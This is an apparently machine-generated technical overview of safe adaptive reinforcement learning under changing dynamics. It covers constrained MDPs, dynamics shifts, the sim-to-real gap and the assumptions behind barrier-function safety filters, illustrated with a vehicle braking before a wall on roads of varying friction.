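# Safe adaptive reinforcement learning under changing dynamics: what simulation can show before deployment

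## Keeping a learning controller within bounds when the system changes

Safe adaptive reinforcement learning, a field between machine learning and control engineering, studies controllers that learn by trial and error to run a physical system and must keep it within safety limits even after its behavior changes. For example, a road may turn wet under a car, a robot may lose a leg, or a patient may respond to a drug more strongly than earlier patients did. Developers typically train and test these controllers in simulation before trying them on real equipment. The practical question behind much of the research is how well performance in simulation predicts performance on that equipment.

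### States, actions, rewards and costs

In reinforcement learning, a controller acts on a system in small time steps. At each step it observes the system's *state*, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, and chooses an *action*, such as how hard to brake. The system moves to a new state, and the controller receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is usually a neural network. The *dynamics* are the rule for how the next state depends on the current state and action. Because they may involve chance, they are usually written as p(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and the *return* is the total reward in it. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the policy achieves a high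 average return.

Many algorithms of this kind start without a model of the dynamics and learn by trying actions, at first more or less at random. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that to learn more about a system, the algorithm has to take actions that look worse than the best one so far, and some of those may be unsafe.

A designer can put safety into the reward by subtracting points for a collision, but then the policy trades collisions against speed at whatever exchange rate the designer happened to pick. The standard model of safe reinforcement learning keeps the two apart. It is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. Beside the reward r it has a *cost* c, a number that the designer charges for unsafe behaviour, and a *cost budget* d:

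maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all episodes the policy could produce, and γ, a number a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. For example, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost of 1 to each time step in which a simulated running robot exceeds 3.2096 m/s. The cost term has the same mathematical form as the return, so methods for maximising return carry over to it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives this as a reason for the model's popularity.

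The budget applies to the average cost, though. Suppose a designer assigns a cost of 1 to each episode that ends in a collision, ignores discounting, and sets the budget at 0.01, and the road turns slippery in one episode out of 200. A controller that crashes whenever the road turns slippery, and never otherwise, has an expected cost of 0.005. That is half the budget, so the controller counts as a valid solution.

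A limit on expected cost is a form of *soft safety*. *Hard safety* demands that the limit hold at every step of every episode:

P[ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ ] = 1 for every step t

where ξ is the highest cost that the designer allows on a single step. Brunke and colleagues put a probabilistic level between the two, at which the constraint holds with at least some chosen probability, and they place the CMDP's average on the lowest of their three levels, where a method encourages safety without guaranteeing it at each step. The levels do connect. The chance that an episode contains any unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate one formulation to another. So a budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode, without discounting, does ensure that at most one episode in a hundred contains such a step. No budget above zero rules them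 out.

Whether the average is good enough depends on what a violation does to the system. Conventional algorithms assume that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other, but Wachi and colleagues note that this assumption fails when the system cannot recover from a catastrophic action. An average over many seconds is a fair measure for a robot that can slow down after running too fast for a second, but not for a car that has hit a wall and cannot continue. Coursey and colleagues call even transient violations during adaptation unacceptable in physical systems, yet they model safety as a soft constraint so that they can study the trade-off between safety and adaptation. That is reasonable for an experiment, but the results concern average cost and cannot support a claim about every step.

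### A vehicle, a wall and a wet road

A small example shows what a change in the dynamics does to all this. A vehicle approaches a wall at 10 m/s and must stop before it gets there. Its greatest deceleration is the friction of the road times 9.81 m/s², so from speed v it needs at least

stopping distance = v² / (2 × friction × 9.81)

| Friction | Greatest deceleration | Distance needed from 10 m/s | Highest speed that allows a stop within 9 m |
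|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (dry) | 7.8 m/s² | 6.4 m | 11.9 m/s |
| 0.4 (wet) | 3.9 m/s² | 12.7 m | 8.4 m/s |
| 0.1 (ice) | 1.0 m/s² | 51.0 m | 4.2 m/s |

Suppose the vehicle is 9 m from the wall on the dry road, where it can stop with 2.6 m to spare. If friction then halves, the vehicle needs 12.7 m to stop, even though its position and speed are unchanged. With full braking from that instant, it still hits the wall at 5.4 m/s, so no controller, learned or otherwise, can prevent the collision.

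The *safe set* is the set of states from which some available sequence of actions keeps the system within its limits. For the vehicle, it contains every pair of distance and speed in which the distance is at least the stopping distance. A distance of 9 m at a speed of 10 m/s is in the set when friction is 0.8 but outside it when friction is 0.4. A change in the dynamics moves the boundary of the set, so the system can end up outside it even if its state has not changed. Control barrier functions, which are non-negative on the safe set and restrict the actions available near its edge, therefore also depend on friction.

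If friction instead halves a little farther from the wall, at 14 m, the vehicle is still inside the safe set afterwards, with 1.3 m to spare. It covers that distance in about an eighth of a second, and full braking that begins within that time stops it short of the wall. The time between a change in the dynamics and the controller's adjustment to it is the *adaptation transient*, and here its length determines whether the vehicle crashes. A controller that drove perfectly on wet roads after the first second would still crash, even though it would look excellent on most measures of adaptation.

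In this simple model, the controller also cannot detect a wet road until it brakes hard, because the road only caps the deceleration. As long as the controller asks for less than 3.9 m/s², the vehicle moves exactly as it would on a dry road, and no record of its motion, however long, can reveal the difference. A policy that brakes late, say at 7 m because that is enough on a dry road, therefore gets its first evidence of the wet road during a stop it began too late. Real cars offer other clues, such as slight wheel slip or a rain sensor, but a controller may still have to do something risky to find out what it needs to know.

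### What changes, and how

Friction in this example is a *hidden parameter*, meaning that it affects the dynamics but the controller cannot measure it directly. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand et al., 2025) extends the CMDP to include hidden parameters. In this version, the dynamics depend on a parameter φ, such as friction or gravity, drawn from a probability distribution. The policy must rely on a summary of the dynamics that the system computes from observed transitions.

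In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) define a *dynamics shift* as a change after training in p(s′ | s, a), the distribution of next states given the current state and action. Under this definition, obstacles that move one cell per step by a fixed rule do not cause a shift, even though they constantly change the scene. A shift occurs if the obstacles start to move at random or two cells at a time.

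Shifts differ in when they happen. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish changes between training and deployment from changes during operation, and allow for both at once. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides changes during operation into those between episodes and those within an episode. If the change comes between episodes, the road is wet from the start and the vehicle has the whole approach in which to detect it, whereas the 9 m case is a change within an episode. Kwon and colleagues motivate their method with parameters that often change across episodes. In *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the parameter changes within episodes at irregular intervals, so a controller cannot learn when to expect a change.

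The speed of the change also matters. Coursey and colleagues study abrupt, drastic changes, such as a robot losing a leg, and they tell the learning algorithm when each change occurs. The algorithm therefore doesn't have to detect the change, although detection is most of the problem in the braking example. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) studies gradual drift, in which a hidden parameter follows a path such as a noisy sine wave. Drift gives a controller more time to gather evidence, but an estimate that constantly lags behind falling friction will be slightly too optimistic.

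Shifts also differ in how they relate to the training. If training covered friction from 0.3 to 0.9, a test at 0.4 lies inside that range and a test on ice lies outside it. To learn how a controller copes with something new, researchers test it on a *held-out shift*, a change they kept out of training. A shift can be new even when its values lie inside the training range. If friction stayed constant within every training episode, a drop from 0.8 to 0.4 halfway through an episode is new to the policy.

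The last distinction is between parametric and structural change. Halved friction is a parametric change because the equation for stopping distance still holds with a different friction value. A 0.2-second brake delay is a structural change because the equation leaves it out. With this delay, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s on the dry road needs 8.4 m to stop instead of 6.4 m. Lowering the friction value to 0.61 would make the equation fit that distance, but it would then predict 2.1 m at 5 m/s, where the vehicle needs 2.6 m. No single friction value reproduces the delay at every speed, so a controller that can only re-estimate friction will get the stopping distance wrong at some speeds.

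These categories affect how far a result generalizes. Wibowo and colleagues ran three standard learning algorithms in a small grid world, changed one part of the interaction at a time, and compared the results with published benchmarks. The ranking of methods depended on which part had changed, and no method ranked first in every case. The same reasoning applies to vehicles, although a grid world is far simpler. A controller's success on wet roads doesn't show that it can handle slow brakes.

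### How controllers respond

One response is to use a fixed policy designed for the worst case. A cautious vehicle treats every road as if friction were 0.4. It never exceeds 8.4 m/s at 9 m from a wall, so it has already slowed down when rain starts, and this is the only response that prevents a crash in that case. However, the vehicle also drives slowly on every dry day. Control engineers have long known this approach as robust control, and Brunke and colleagues report that designing for the worst case usually yields poor performance. The approach also requires a correct worst case, since a vehicle prepared for friction of 0.4 still hits the wall on ice. Domain randomisation is a related learning method that trains one policy across many simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters.

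A second family of controllers keeps the network's weights fixed after training and infers the hidden parameter during operation. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write such a policy as π_θ(a | o, C), where θ is the fixed weights, a is the action, o is the present observation, and C is the context, typically a record of recent observations, actions and rewards. Kwon and colleagues, for example, train a set of basis functions before deployment, which are neural networks whose weighted sum predicts the next state. During operation, they fit the coefficients of that sum to the observed transitions by least squares, and the policy takes these few coefficients as an extra input. This approach can be fast, but it is weakest just after a shift, when most of the record still describes the old system. Run and Ding's main theme is that evidence that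 was correct when the controller gathered it can become misleading, and may become useful again if the old conditions return.

Other controllers keep training while they run. In the simplest version, each update is θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), which moves the weights θ a small step, with step size α, in the direction that reduces an error L on the new data. Retraining can in principle cope with changes that nobody foresaw, including structural ones. But the controller has to collect the data from the changed system while using a policy that does not yet suit it. The updates can also overwrite what the network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Coursey and colleagues give the example of a rover on Mars that returns to a type of terrain it has already crossed and should not have to learn it again. Forgetting is a more serious concern for safety, because the network may lose the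 skill that kept the rover upright.

These families overlap. Brunke and colleagues describe adaptive controllers that update the last layer of a network quickly and the inner layers slowly, so that the inner layers serve as memory. A designer can also add a *safety filter* to any of these controllers, which checks each proposed action and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. The filter also relies on assumptions about the dynamics, so a change in the system affects both the filter and the policy it supervises.

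### Two traditions and their simulators

The problem is older than reinforcement learning. In adaptive control, the controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs. Engineers were flying such controllers on experimental aircraft in the 1960s. Mathematical proofs can guarantee stability, meaning roughly that the system's motion stays bounded. But the classical methods need to know the form of the equations in advance and can estimate only some of the numbers in them. Brunke and colleagues add that these methods tend to overfit to the latest observations and that their estimates do not in general converge to the true values, so a controller can be stable even if its estimate of friction, for example, is never correct.

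Reinforcement learning removed the need for a known model, and safe reinforcement learning then reintroduced constraints, largely through the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). By 2021, Brunke and colleagues counted more than a thousand publications on safe reinforcement learning, up from tens a few years earlier. Coursey and colleagues observe that most of this work assumes a fixed environment. Conversely, Kwon and colleagues find that methods that adapt to hidden parameters typically have no explicit mechanism for enforcing safety while adapting.

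Both lines of learning research depend heavily on simulators. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasons: a robot can fall in simulation without harm, modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, and an experimenter can repeat a test exactly, which real hardware does not allow. Simulators are also useful for studying shifts, because the experimenter can halve the friction at exactly 9 m from the wall and know that nothing else changed.

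What a simulator cannot do is match the real system completely. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between a simulator's dynamics and those of the real system. Aljalbout and colleagues, who call it the reality gap and count differences in sensing as well, express the dynamics part as an average:

gap = E₍ₛ,ₐ₎[ D( p_sim(· | s, a) ‖ p_real(· | s, a) ) ]

D measures how far apart the two predictions of the next state are, and the average is over the states and actions that occur on the real system. The gap again comes from two kinds of error. Parametric errors are wrong values for quantities such as friction, which is hard to measure and may change over time. Structural errors come from effects missing from the simulator. For example, a battery's voltage may sag under load, so that the real motors deliver less torque than the simulated ones. Simulators also seldom represent wear and heat.

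Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. The performance gap can be small even when the other gap is large, if the policy tolerates the differences between simulation and reality. A small performance gap is enough for many tasks, but it is less reassuring about safety. A vehicle that stops 10 cm short of the wall and one that touches it at walking pace may earn nearly the same return if the reward mostly measures speed. Training can also make matters worse, because a policy can learn to raise its return by exploiting the simulator's errors. A policy that succeeds because of a flaw in the contact model will fail on hardware, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that transferring such policies can endanger the robot and people nearby.

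### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence settle different questions about whether a controller will stay within its limits. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many situations. For example, one could prove that the vehicle, travelling at 10 m/s, will avoid a collision if it brakes fully from at least 12.7 m away and the friction coefficient is 0.4 or higher. The proof shows that safety follows from these assumptions, but measurements are needed to determine whether the road's friction ever drops below 0.4.

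Simulation experiments show how particular controllers behaved under particular shifts, and they are often the only evidence for neural-network policies that are too complicated for a proof. Their value depends heavily on what the experimenters record. Run and Ding point out that two controllers can have similar average returns even if one recovers immediately after each shift while the other fails catastrophically and does well in between. Wibowo and colleagues therefore report the immediate drop in performance separately and include recovery time in their adaptation score. For the braking vehicle, the key measure is the number of collisions during the transient, because recovery time is meaningless after a collision.

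A controller may pass every simulated run by luck, or because the experimenters missed the conditions in which it fails. Statistical tests address luck by putting an upper bound on the failure rate under the sampled conditions. To find missed cases, experimenters can search for combinations of speed, distance and moment of change that make the controller fail. Both methods assume that the simulator's physics is accurate. Running each controller on the same task in simulation and on hardware can show whether the simulator predicted the failures that occurred, or at least ranked the controllers correctly. All of this evidence can inform the decision about how much testing, and with what safeguards, must come before an adaptive controller takes over a real aircraft, but flight records and the rules that engineers and regulators have drawn from them bear on that decision more directly.

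## Safety filters that allow for an uncertain model: what the proofs guarantee

Most proofs about learned controllers concern the safety filter rather than the policy, because the filter may be only a few lines of algebra. If the filter allows only actions that keep the system in its safe set, the system stays safe however poor the policy is. The methods below differ mainly in how they account for errors in the filter's model of the dynamics.

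### The barrier condition, worked on the braking vehicle

For the vehicle approaching a wall, a natural control barrier function (CBF) is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

h = distance − v² / (2 × friction × 9.81)

If the vehicle brakes with deceleration a, its distance from the wall shrinks at the rate v and its speed falls at the rate a, which gives

dh/dt = −v + v × a / (friction × 9.81)

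The first term is the distance the vehicle covers, and the second is the reduction in its stopping distance as it slows down. Under full braking, a equals friction × 9.81, so the two terms cancel and h stays constant. Under lighter braking, h falls.

A CBF filter lets h fall, but only at a rate in proportion to what is left of it:

dh/dt ≥ −α h

The designer chooses the rate constant α. As long as the condition holds, h cannot drop below h₀e^(−αt), where h₀ is its starting value, and that curve never reaches zero. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, a property that control engineers call *forward invariance*. Putting the two formulas together gives a condition on the brakes:

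a ≥ friction × 9.81 × (1 − α h / v)

Suppose the vehicle comes round a bend at 10 m/s and there is a wall 8 m ahead. The filter's model uses a friction coefficient of 0.8, and α is 1 per second. Then h is 1.6 m and the filter requires about 6.6 m/s² of braking. If the policy proposes only 2 m/s², the filter raises it to 6.6, but it would leave a proposed 7 unchanged. In systems with several actions, the filter searches at each time step for the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. The search is fast if the action enters the equations of motion linearly (a *control-affine* system).

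If the true friction is 0.4, the wet road allows a deceleration of at most 3.9 m/s², so the brakes cannot deliver what the filter commands. Computed with the correct friction, h was already −4.7 m when the wall came into view, and the vehicle hits the wall at 6.1 m/s even under full braking. The proof of forward invariance is correct, but it assumes a friction of 0.8.

A filter with a wrong model can still prevent a crash, which can mislead a tester. Suppose the wall is in view from far away and the policy never brakes. With α at 1 per second, the filter starts to brake gently at 16.4 m. When the braking it requires passes 3.9 m/s², the vehicle has slowed to 7.7 m/s and is still inside the true safe set, with about 6 cm to spare. With α at 2 per second, the filter first intervenes at 11.4 m, too late for the vehicle to stop on the wet road. A simulation with the lower setting would show the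 filter coping with a halving of friction, but only because the choice of α happened to leave a margin that nobody had calculated.

### A fixed margin for the worst case

The simplest fix is to enforce the safety condition for the worst dynamics allowed. For the vehicle, the designer computes h with the lowest friction expected, say 0.4. If the vehicle starts in the resulting smaller safe set, the filter never requires an acceleration above 3.9 m/s², which is achievable on every road in the assumed range. More generally, if the unknown part of the dynamics can lower dh/dt by at most W, the designer subtracts W from the computed dh/dt and requires the result to be at least −αh.

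Like the cautious vehicle that treats every road as wet, this filter needs no time to adapt but reduces performance on dry days. With α at 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, it starts to brake at 22.7 m, compared with 16.4 m for the filter that assumes a dry road. If a wall may appear 8 m ahead, the vehicle must be driving at 7.9 m/s or less before it reaches the bend. Covering ice as well lowers the limit to 4.0 m/s.

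### A margin that shrinks with the estimate

Adaptive filters try to recover the lost performance by estimating the unknown parameter during operation. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) is an early example. It is difficult to guarantee safety while the estimate is still wrong, but the standard argument does so.

Take an unmeasured downhill slope that adds an acceleration θ to the vehicle, and suppose for now that the brakes are as strong as the filter needs. With an estimate θ̂ of the slope,

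dh/dt = (the rate computed with θ̂) + s × (θ − θ̂)

where s is the sensitivity of the rate to the slope. The controller cannot compute the last term. The proof therefore follows a second quantity,

H = h − (θ − θ̂)² / (2Γ)

and the controller updates its estimate by dθ̂/dt = −Γs, where the *adaptation gain* Γ sets the speed of the update. If θ is constant, the squared term then changes at just the rate that cancels the unknown one. What remains of dH/dt is the part the controller can compute. In the simplest version the filter keeps that part from going negative, so H never falls. Since h is never smaller than H, h stays non-negative too.

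For the argument to hold, H must be non-negative at the start, so h must begin at or above the square of the largest possible error divided by 2Γ. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) defines a similarly tightened safe set, whose margin depends on the largest possible parameter error and the gain. With a largest error of 0.5 m/s² and a gain of 0.1, the margin in the slope example is 1.25 m. If the road then steepens so that the error becomes 1.0 m/s², the margin would have to be 5 m, and the update law does not provide the extra distance because the cancellation works only when θ is constant.

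The update also does not depend on how well θ̂ predicts the vehicle's motion. It moves the estimate towards steeper slopes, for which the filter brakes harder, so θ̂ may never approach the true value. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) uses an update law in which the safety margin depends on the accuracy of the estimate. The paper proves that the system stays in the safe set even if the data never vary enough to identify the parameter, and that the filter allows every action a worst-case filter would allow. In simulations of adaptive cruise control, a wheeled robot and a drone flying through a narrow gate, the method recovered performance lost under worst-case filters, without a safety violation. The proof covers parameters that stay constant within known bounds.

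Another approach keeps a set of possible parameter values and discards those that new measurements rule out. The filter in *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) can use such sets, provided the true value always lies inside. For the braking vehicle, the set might start as all friction values from 0.4 to 0.8. If the driver tests the brakes well before the wall and the vehicle decelerates at 5.9 m/s², friction must be at least 0.6, and the distance required at 10 m/s falls from 12.7 to 8.5 m. But the set can only shrink. If the road turns wet after the test and friction drops to 0.4, the true value lies outside the set, and the filter still assumes friction of at least 0.6. A designer who knows that friction falls by at most 0.05 per second can lower the bound at that rate after the test, but the benefit of the test is then gone after four seconds.

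Friction is harder to handle than a slope because only hard braking reveals it and a change in friction also changes h itself. Lopez and Slotine (*Unmatched Control Barrier Functions*, 2022) use a family of barrier functions that covers all possible models, and the estimate selects among them. On the road, this would mean one h for each friction value. When the estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 at a distance of 8 m, h drops from 1.6 to −4.7 m before the vehicle has moved. Lopez and Slotine note that combining the family with the estimate does not by itself guarantee forward invariance, and they restore the guarantee by adjusting the adaptation gain online. This adjustment controls how the estimate changes, but friction on a real road may drop faster than any estimate can follow.

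Some designs apply the barrier condition to a known reference model instead of the uncertain system. In *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026), the filter keeps the reference model safe, and an adaptive controller makes the real system follow it. The filter must leave a margin for the distance between the two, which is largest while the controller is still adapting. If the reference vehicle brakes at 6.6 m/s² and the real one manages only 3.9 m/s², the real vehicle is 1.3 m ahead after one second, and adaptation cannot close that gap while the brakes are already at their limit.

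### A learned model with error bars

All of these filters need the form of the equations in advance. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, learn the missing part from data instead. Their method, RL-CBF, writes the dynamics as

next state = f(s) + g(s) × a + d(s)

where f and g form a rough known model and d is whatever that model leaves out. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that fits a function to data and attaches an error bar to each prediction, estimates d. The filter then predicts the next state pessimistically, a chosen number of standard deviations to the bad side, and requires h at the next step to be at least (1 − η) times h now. The constant η, between 0 and 1, plays the part of α in discrete time. As data accumulate, the error bars narrow and the filter intervenes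 less.

If no available action meets the condition, the filter picks the action that comes closest to meeting it. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the condition can always be met, the system stays in the safe set with probability 1 − δ. The designer sets δ by choosing the width of the error bars. If the filter misses the condition by up to ε, the guarantee covers a larger set, in which h may fall to −ε/η. With η at 0.1, a shortfall of 0.1 m per step allows h to fall to −1 m, which means a collision for the braking vehicle.

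Tests of RL-CBF used two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. In one simulation, the policy had to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, while the known model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. The pendulum never left that range during training with the filter, but it went far outside the range under both algorithms when the filter was absent. Early in training, the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the range. By the end it no longer intervened, because RL-CBF trains the policy around the corrected actions.

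The other simulation had five cars in a line, with the policy driving the fourth. Its model left out the car's drag, and the simulator added random noise to every car's acceleration. With the filter, the cars always stayed at least the required 2 m apart, whereas almost every trial without it included a collision. DDPG failed to learn a good driving policy but stayed safe with the filter, which is the clearest evidence that safety did not depend on how well the algorithm learned.

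In both simulations the model was wrong but the system never changed, so they don't show how the method would cope with a shift. The Gaussian process updates only between training iterations, so if the system changes during an episode, the filter still uses the old error bars. Worse, the formula for the width of an error bar uses the states where the controller took measurements, but not the results. If a vehicle has driven often on a dry road, the error bars there stay narrow after the road turns wet, even though the predictions are no longer accurate. Conformal prediction, which sizes error bars from past prediction errors, is one way to address this.

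Two standard deviations give 95% confidence for one prediction at one state, but not for a whole episode. If the errors at different steps were independent, the chance that 100 predictions in a row all fell within their error bars would be 0.6%, although a prediction outside its bar need not cause a violation. *Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Luo, Sun and Kapoor, 2022) makes the margin for random noise depend on the number of time steps, so that it covers an entire episode. The margin grows slowly with episode length. For two state variables and a 5% failure probability, an episode of 10,000 steps needs a margin about 25% larger than an episode of 100 steps.

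In the theorem's formula, the unknown part d depends only on the state. For the pendulum, however, the errors in mass and length also change the effect of the motor. Its torque accelerates the real pendulum about 2.7 times as strongly as the model predicts. The filter still worked in simulation, but the proof does not cover this kind of error. An error in the modelled friction under a braking vehicle is of the same kind, because friction changes the effect of braking.

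### Recovery after a violation

In *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation*, Ohnishi, Wang and colleagues (2018) address systems whose dynamics change, for example because a motor fails or a battery weakens. They accept that safety violations are inevitable if the dynamics change without warning, so they prove instead that the system returns to the safe set.

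When h is negative, the barrier condition already requires it to rise towards zero. If h is −4 and η is 0.01, for example, h must be at least −3.96 at the next step. The system must apply this condition with a model it is still learning, so Ohnishi and colleagues choose an update rule that brings the estimate closer to every model that fits the newest observation. They then treat the physical state and the estimate as one system and show that it converges to the set where the state is safe and the model is right.

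The theorem rests on seven assumptions, two of which matter most when the dynamics shift. First, some available action must always satisfy the condition under the current estimate, an assumption Ohnishi and colleagues call somewhat restrictive. Second, a single model must fit all the data. The theorem therefore applies to one abrupt change followed by a constant system, and they leave dynamics that keep changing to future work.

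Ohnishi and colleagues tested their method by simulating the vertical flight of a small quadrotor that had to stay between heights of −3 and 3. After 20 seconds of random actions, they made each unit of motor input five times as strong. With the adaptive model, the quadrotor returned to the safe set and stayed there. With a Gaussian process, it was still slowly approaching the safe set when the run ended three minutes later. They also ran their method on a brushbot, a robot that moves by vibrating its brushes and for which no simulator exists.

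A guarantee of recovery is useful for a drone that leaves its height band in open air, but not for the vehicle in front of the wall, which would crash before it could recover.

### Looking ahead instead of writing down a formula

The braking example has a formula for h because the vehicle moves in a straight line. Finding a valid barrier function for a robot arm is a research problem, and Cheng and colleagues assume that the designer has one.

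*Reachability analysis* computes it. For every state, the computer finds the best possible sequence of actions and records how close the system comes to danger under that sequence:

V(x) = the largest, over all action sequences, of the smallest distance to danger along the way

The safe set contains the states where V is at least zero. For the vehicle, V equals h wherever the vehicle can stop in time. The usual method evaluates V on a grid, and the amount of computation grows steeply with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, four variables need 100 million grid points and six need a trillion. In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai cite three days of computing for a four-variable system and call exact computation intractable beyond five variables. The method is practical for a simple vehicle model whose dynamics are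 known in advance, but not if friction may change during the drive.

A *predictive safety filter* uses no grid and plans only from the current state. At each step it searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposed action, stays within the limits, and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. If it finds none, the system carries out the rest of the last plan that met these conditions. With steps of 0.1 s, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s on the dry road may follow its policy for one more step if it is at least 7.4 m from the wall, which allows 1 m for the step and 6.4 m for stopping. This approach can handle many more state variables than a grid, but the computer must solve a planning problem within every time step.

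*Backup* barrier functions reduce the work by fixing the plan in advance. The computer predicts what would happen if a pre-certified safe controller took over, here one that brakes fully. Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) extend this method to unknown parameters in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*. They predict with estimated parameters, put certified bounds on the estimation error, and tighten the safety condition according to how strongly such errors affect the prediction. The tightening matters on the road because the same error has a larger effect when friction is low. If the friction estimate may be 0.05 too high, a vehicle at 10 m/s needs an extra 0.4 m to stop when the estimate is 0.8, but an extra 1.8 m when it is 0.4. Their proof covers limits on the actions and unknown parameters that change the actions' effect, so it comes closest of the recent results to the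 braking problem.

Shih and colleagues combine reachability with learning. Before deployment, they use reinforcement learning to train a safety policy across many values of an unknown parameter, such as the mass a robot arm carries. During operation, the computer simulates this policy from the current state for every parameter value that is still plausible and takes the worst result as the safety value. If this value is above a threshold, the task policy may take any action for one step; otherwise, the safety policy takes over. New data then narrow the range of plausible parameter values.

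The theorem states that the computed safety value never exceeds the true one over the planning horizon if the true parameter is on a finite list of candidates. The guarantee no longer holds for a continuous range, such as all masses between two limits, because the computer can test only a sample. For that case, the paper relies on simulation. In 200 trials per system, the robot started close to an obstacle, the true mass was up to 30% below the assumed one, and the simulator added noise to the actions. The table gives the share of trials without a collision.

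| Simulated system | State variables | Safe set based on the assumed mass | Safe set updated online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link arm | 4 | 85% | 99.5% |
| Three-link arm | 6 | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| Three-link arm with damped joints | 6 | 64.5% | 87% |
| Quadrotor | 8 | 85% | 95% |

Updating helped in every case, but the three-link arm still hit the obstacle in six trials out of ten. The method depends on a learned safety policy, and no theorem establishes how good that policy is. The damped arm had higher figures even though its damping value was wrong and never updated. Because damping makes a good safety policy easier to learn, those figures are not evidence that the method copes well with a wrong damping value.

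### What happens when one assumption fails

The proofs share a few assumptions. The table shows how much each one matters, using the example of a vehicle approaching at 10 m/s. The filter does not change the policy's actions until the vehicle reaches the edge of the computed safe set, and then it brakes fully. In each row, one assumption is false.

| Assumption | How it fails | Speed at the wall |
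|---|---|---|
| The true dynamics lie within the assumed range | The filter allows for friction down to 0.4, but the road is icy (0.1) | 8.7 m/s |
| The dynamics change slowly or not at all | A brake test shows friction of at least 0.6, then the road drops to 0.4 | 5.8 m/s |
| A safe action is still available | The filter has the correct friction of 0.4, but the wall appears at 8 m | 6.1 m/s |
| The data vary enough to identify the parameter | Gentle braking never reveals the wet road, and the estimate stays at 0.8 | 7.1 m/s |
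| State measurements are accurate | The road is dry, but the speed sensor reads 5% low | 3.1 m/s |
| Delay is negligible | The road is dry, but the brakes respond 0.2 s late | 5.6 m/s |

Every proof assumes, in some form, that the error is bounded. Luo and colleagues require initial data good enough to confine the unknown dynamics to a small region, and they say that without further assumptions the first guess could be arbitrarily bad. Such bounds usually apply to the parameters of a given equation, so a structural change, such as a brake delay, can invalidate the guarantee even if every parameter is within its range.

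The assumption that a safe action exists is easier to overlook, because it is often implicit in the statement that h is a valid barrier function. Luo and colleagues assume that a set which can be kept safe under the rough model can also be kept safe under the true dynamics. This is false for a vehicle whose model uses a friction coefficient of 0.8 on a road where it is 0.4, and learning cannot make it true. Wang and Xu (2023), in *Adaptive Safety-Critical Control for a Class of Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Uncertainties*, check that a safe action exists regardless of the online estimate, so a bad estimate cannot leave the filter with no safe action to choose. Data then tighten the parameter bounds.

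Too little variation in the data harms different designs in different ways. A filter that relies on a single best estimate lets the vehicle crash, as in the table. One that keeps every friction value consistent with the data still allows for 0.4 after a gentle drive, so the vehicle is slow but safe. *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (Ogri, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) requires sufficiently varied data for its learning to converge. One of its conditions on the data cannot be verified in advance, but the controller can monitor it during operation.

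To handle imperfect measurement, the filter in the same work accepts an action only if the barrier condition holds for every state within a known distance of the estimated one. If the vehicle's position may be off by 0.5 m and its speed by 0.5 m/s, the filter must treat a reading of 10 m/s as 10.5 and the wall as half a metre closer. On the dry road, this raises the required distance from 6.4 to 7.5 m. The error bound must also hold during the transient, when the state estimate is least accurate. Ogri and colleagues also assume that the effect of the actions is known and place no limit on their size, so their guarantee does not cover a loss of grip. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) takes a similar approach to measurement error and, where the full condition cannot be met, guarantees only that the system stays in an enlarged set.

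Delay can come from the filter itself. Shih and colleagues report an average of 0.25 s to recompute the safety value for the three-link arm, and a vehicle at 10 m/s covers 2.5 m in that time. If the delay is known, a designer can correct for it by predicting the state at the end of the delay and applying the barrier condition to that prediction. For a 0.2 s brake delay at 10 m/s, the filter would treat the wall as 2 m closer. But the prediction uses the same model of the dynamics as the rest of the filter, so if the vehicle is already braking on a road that has just turned wet, it will be farther along than predicted.

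## Training across many simulators: what the proofs guarantee

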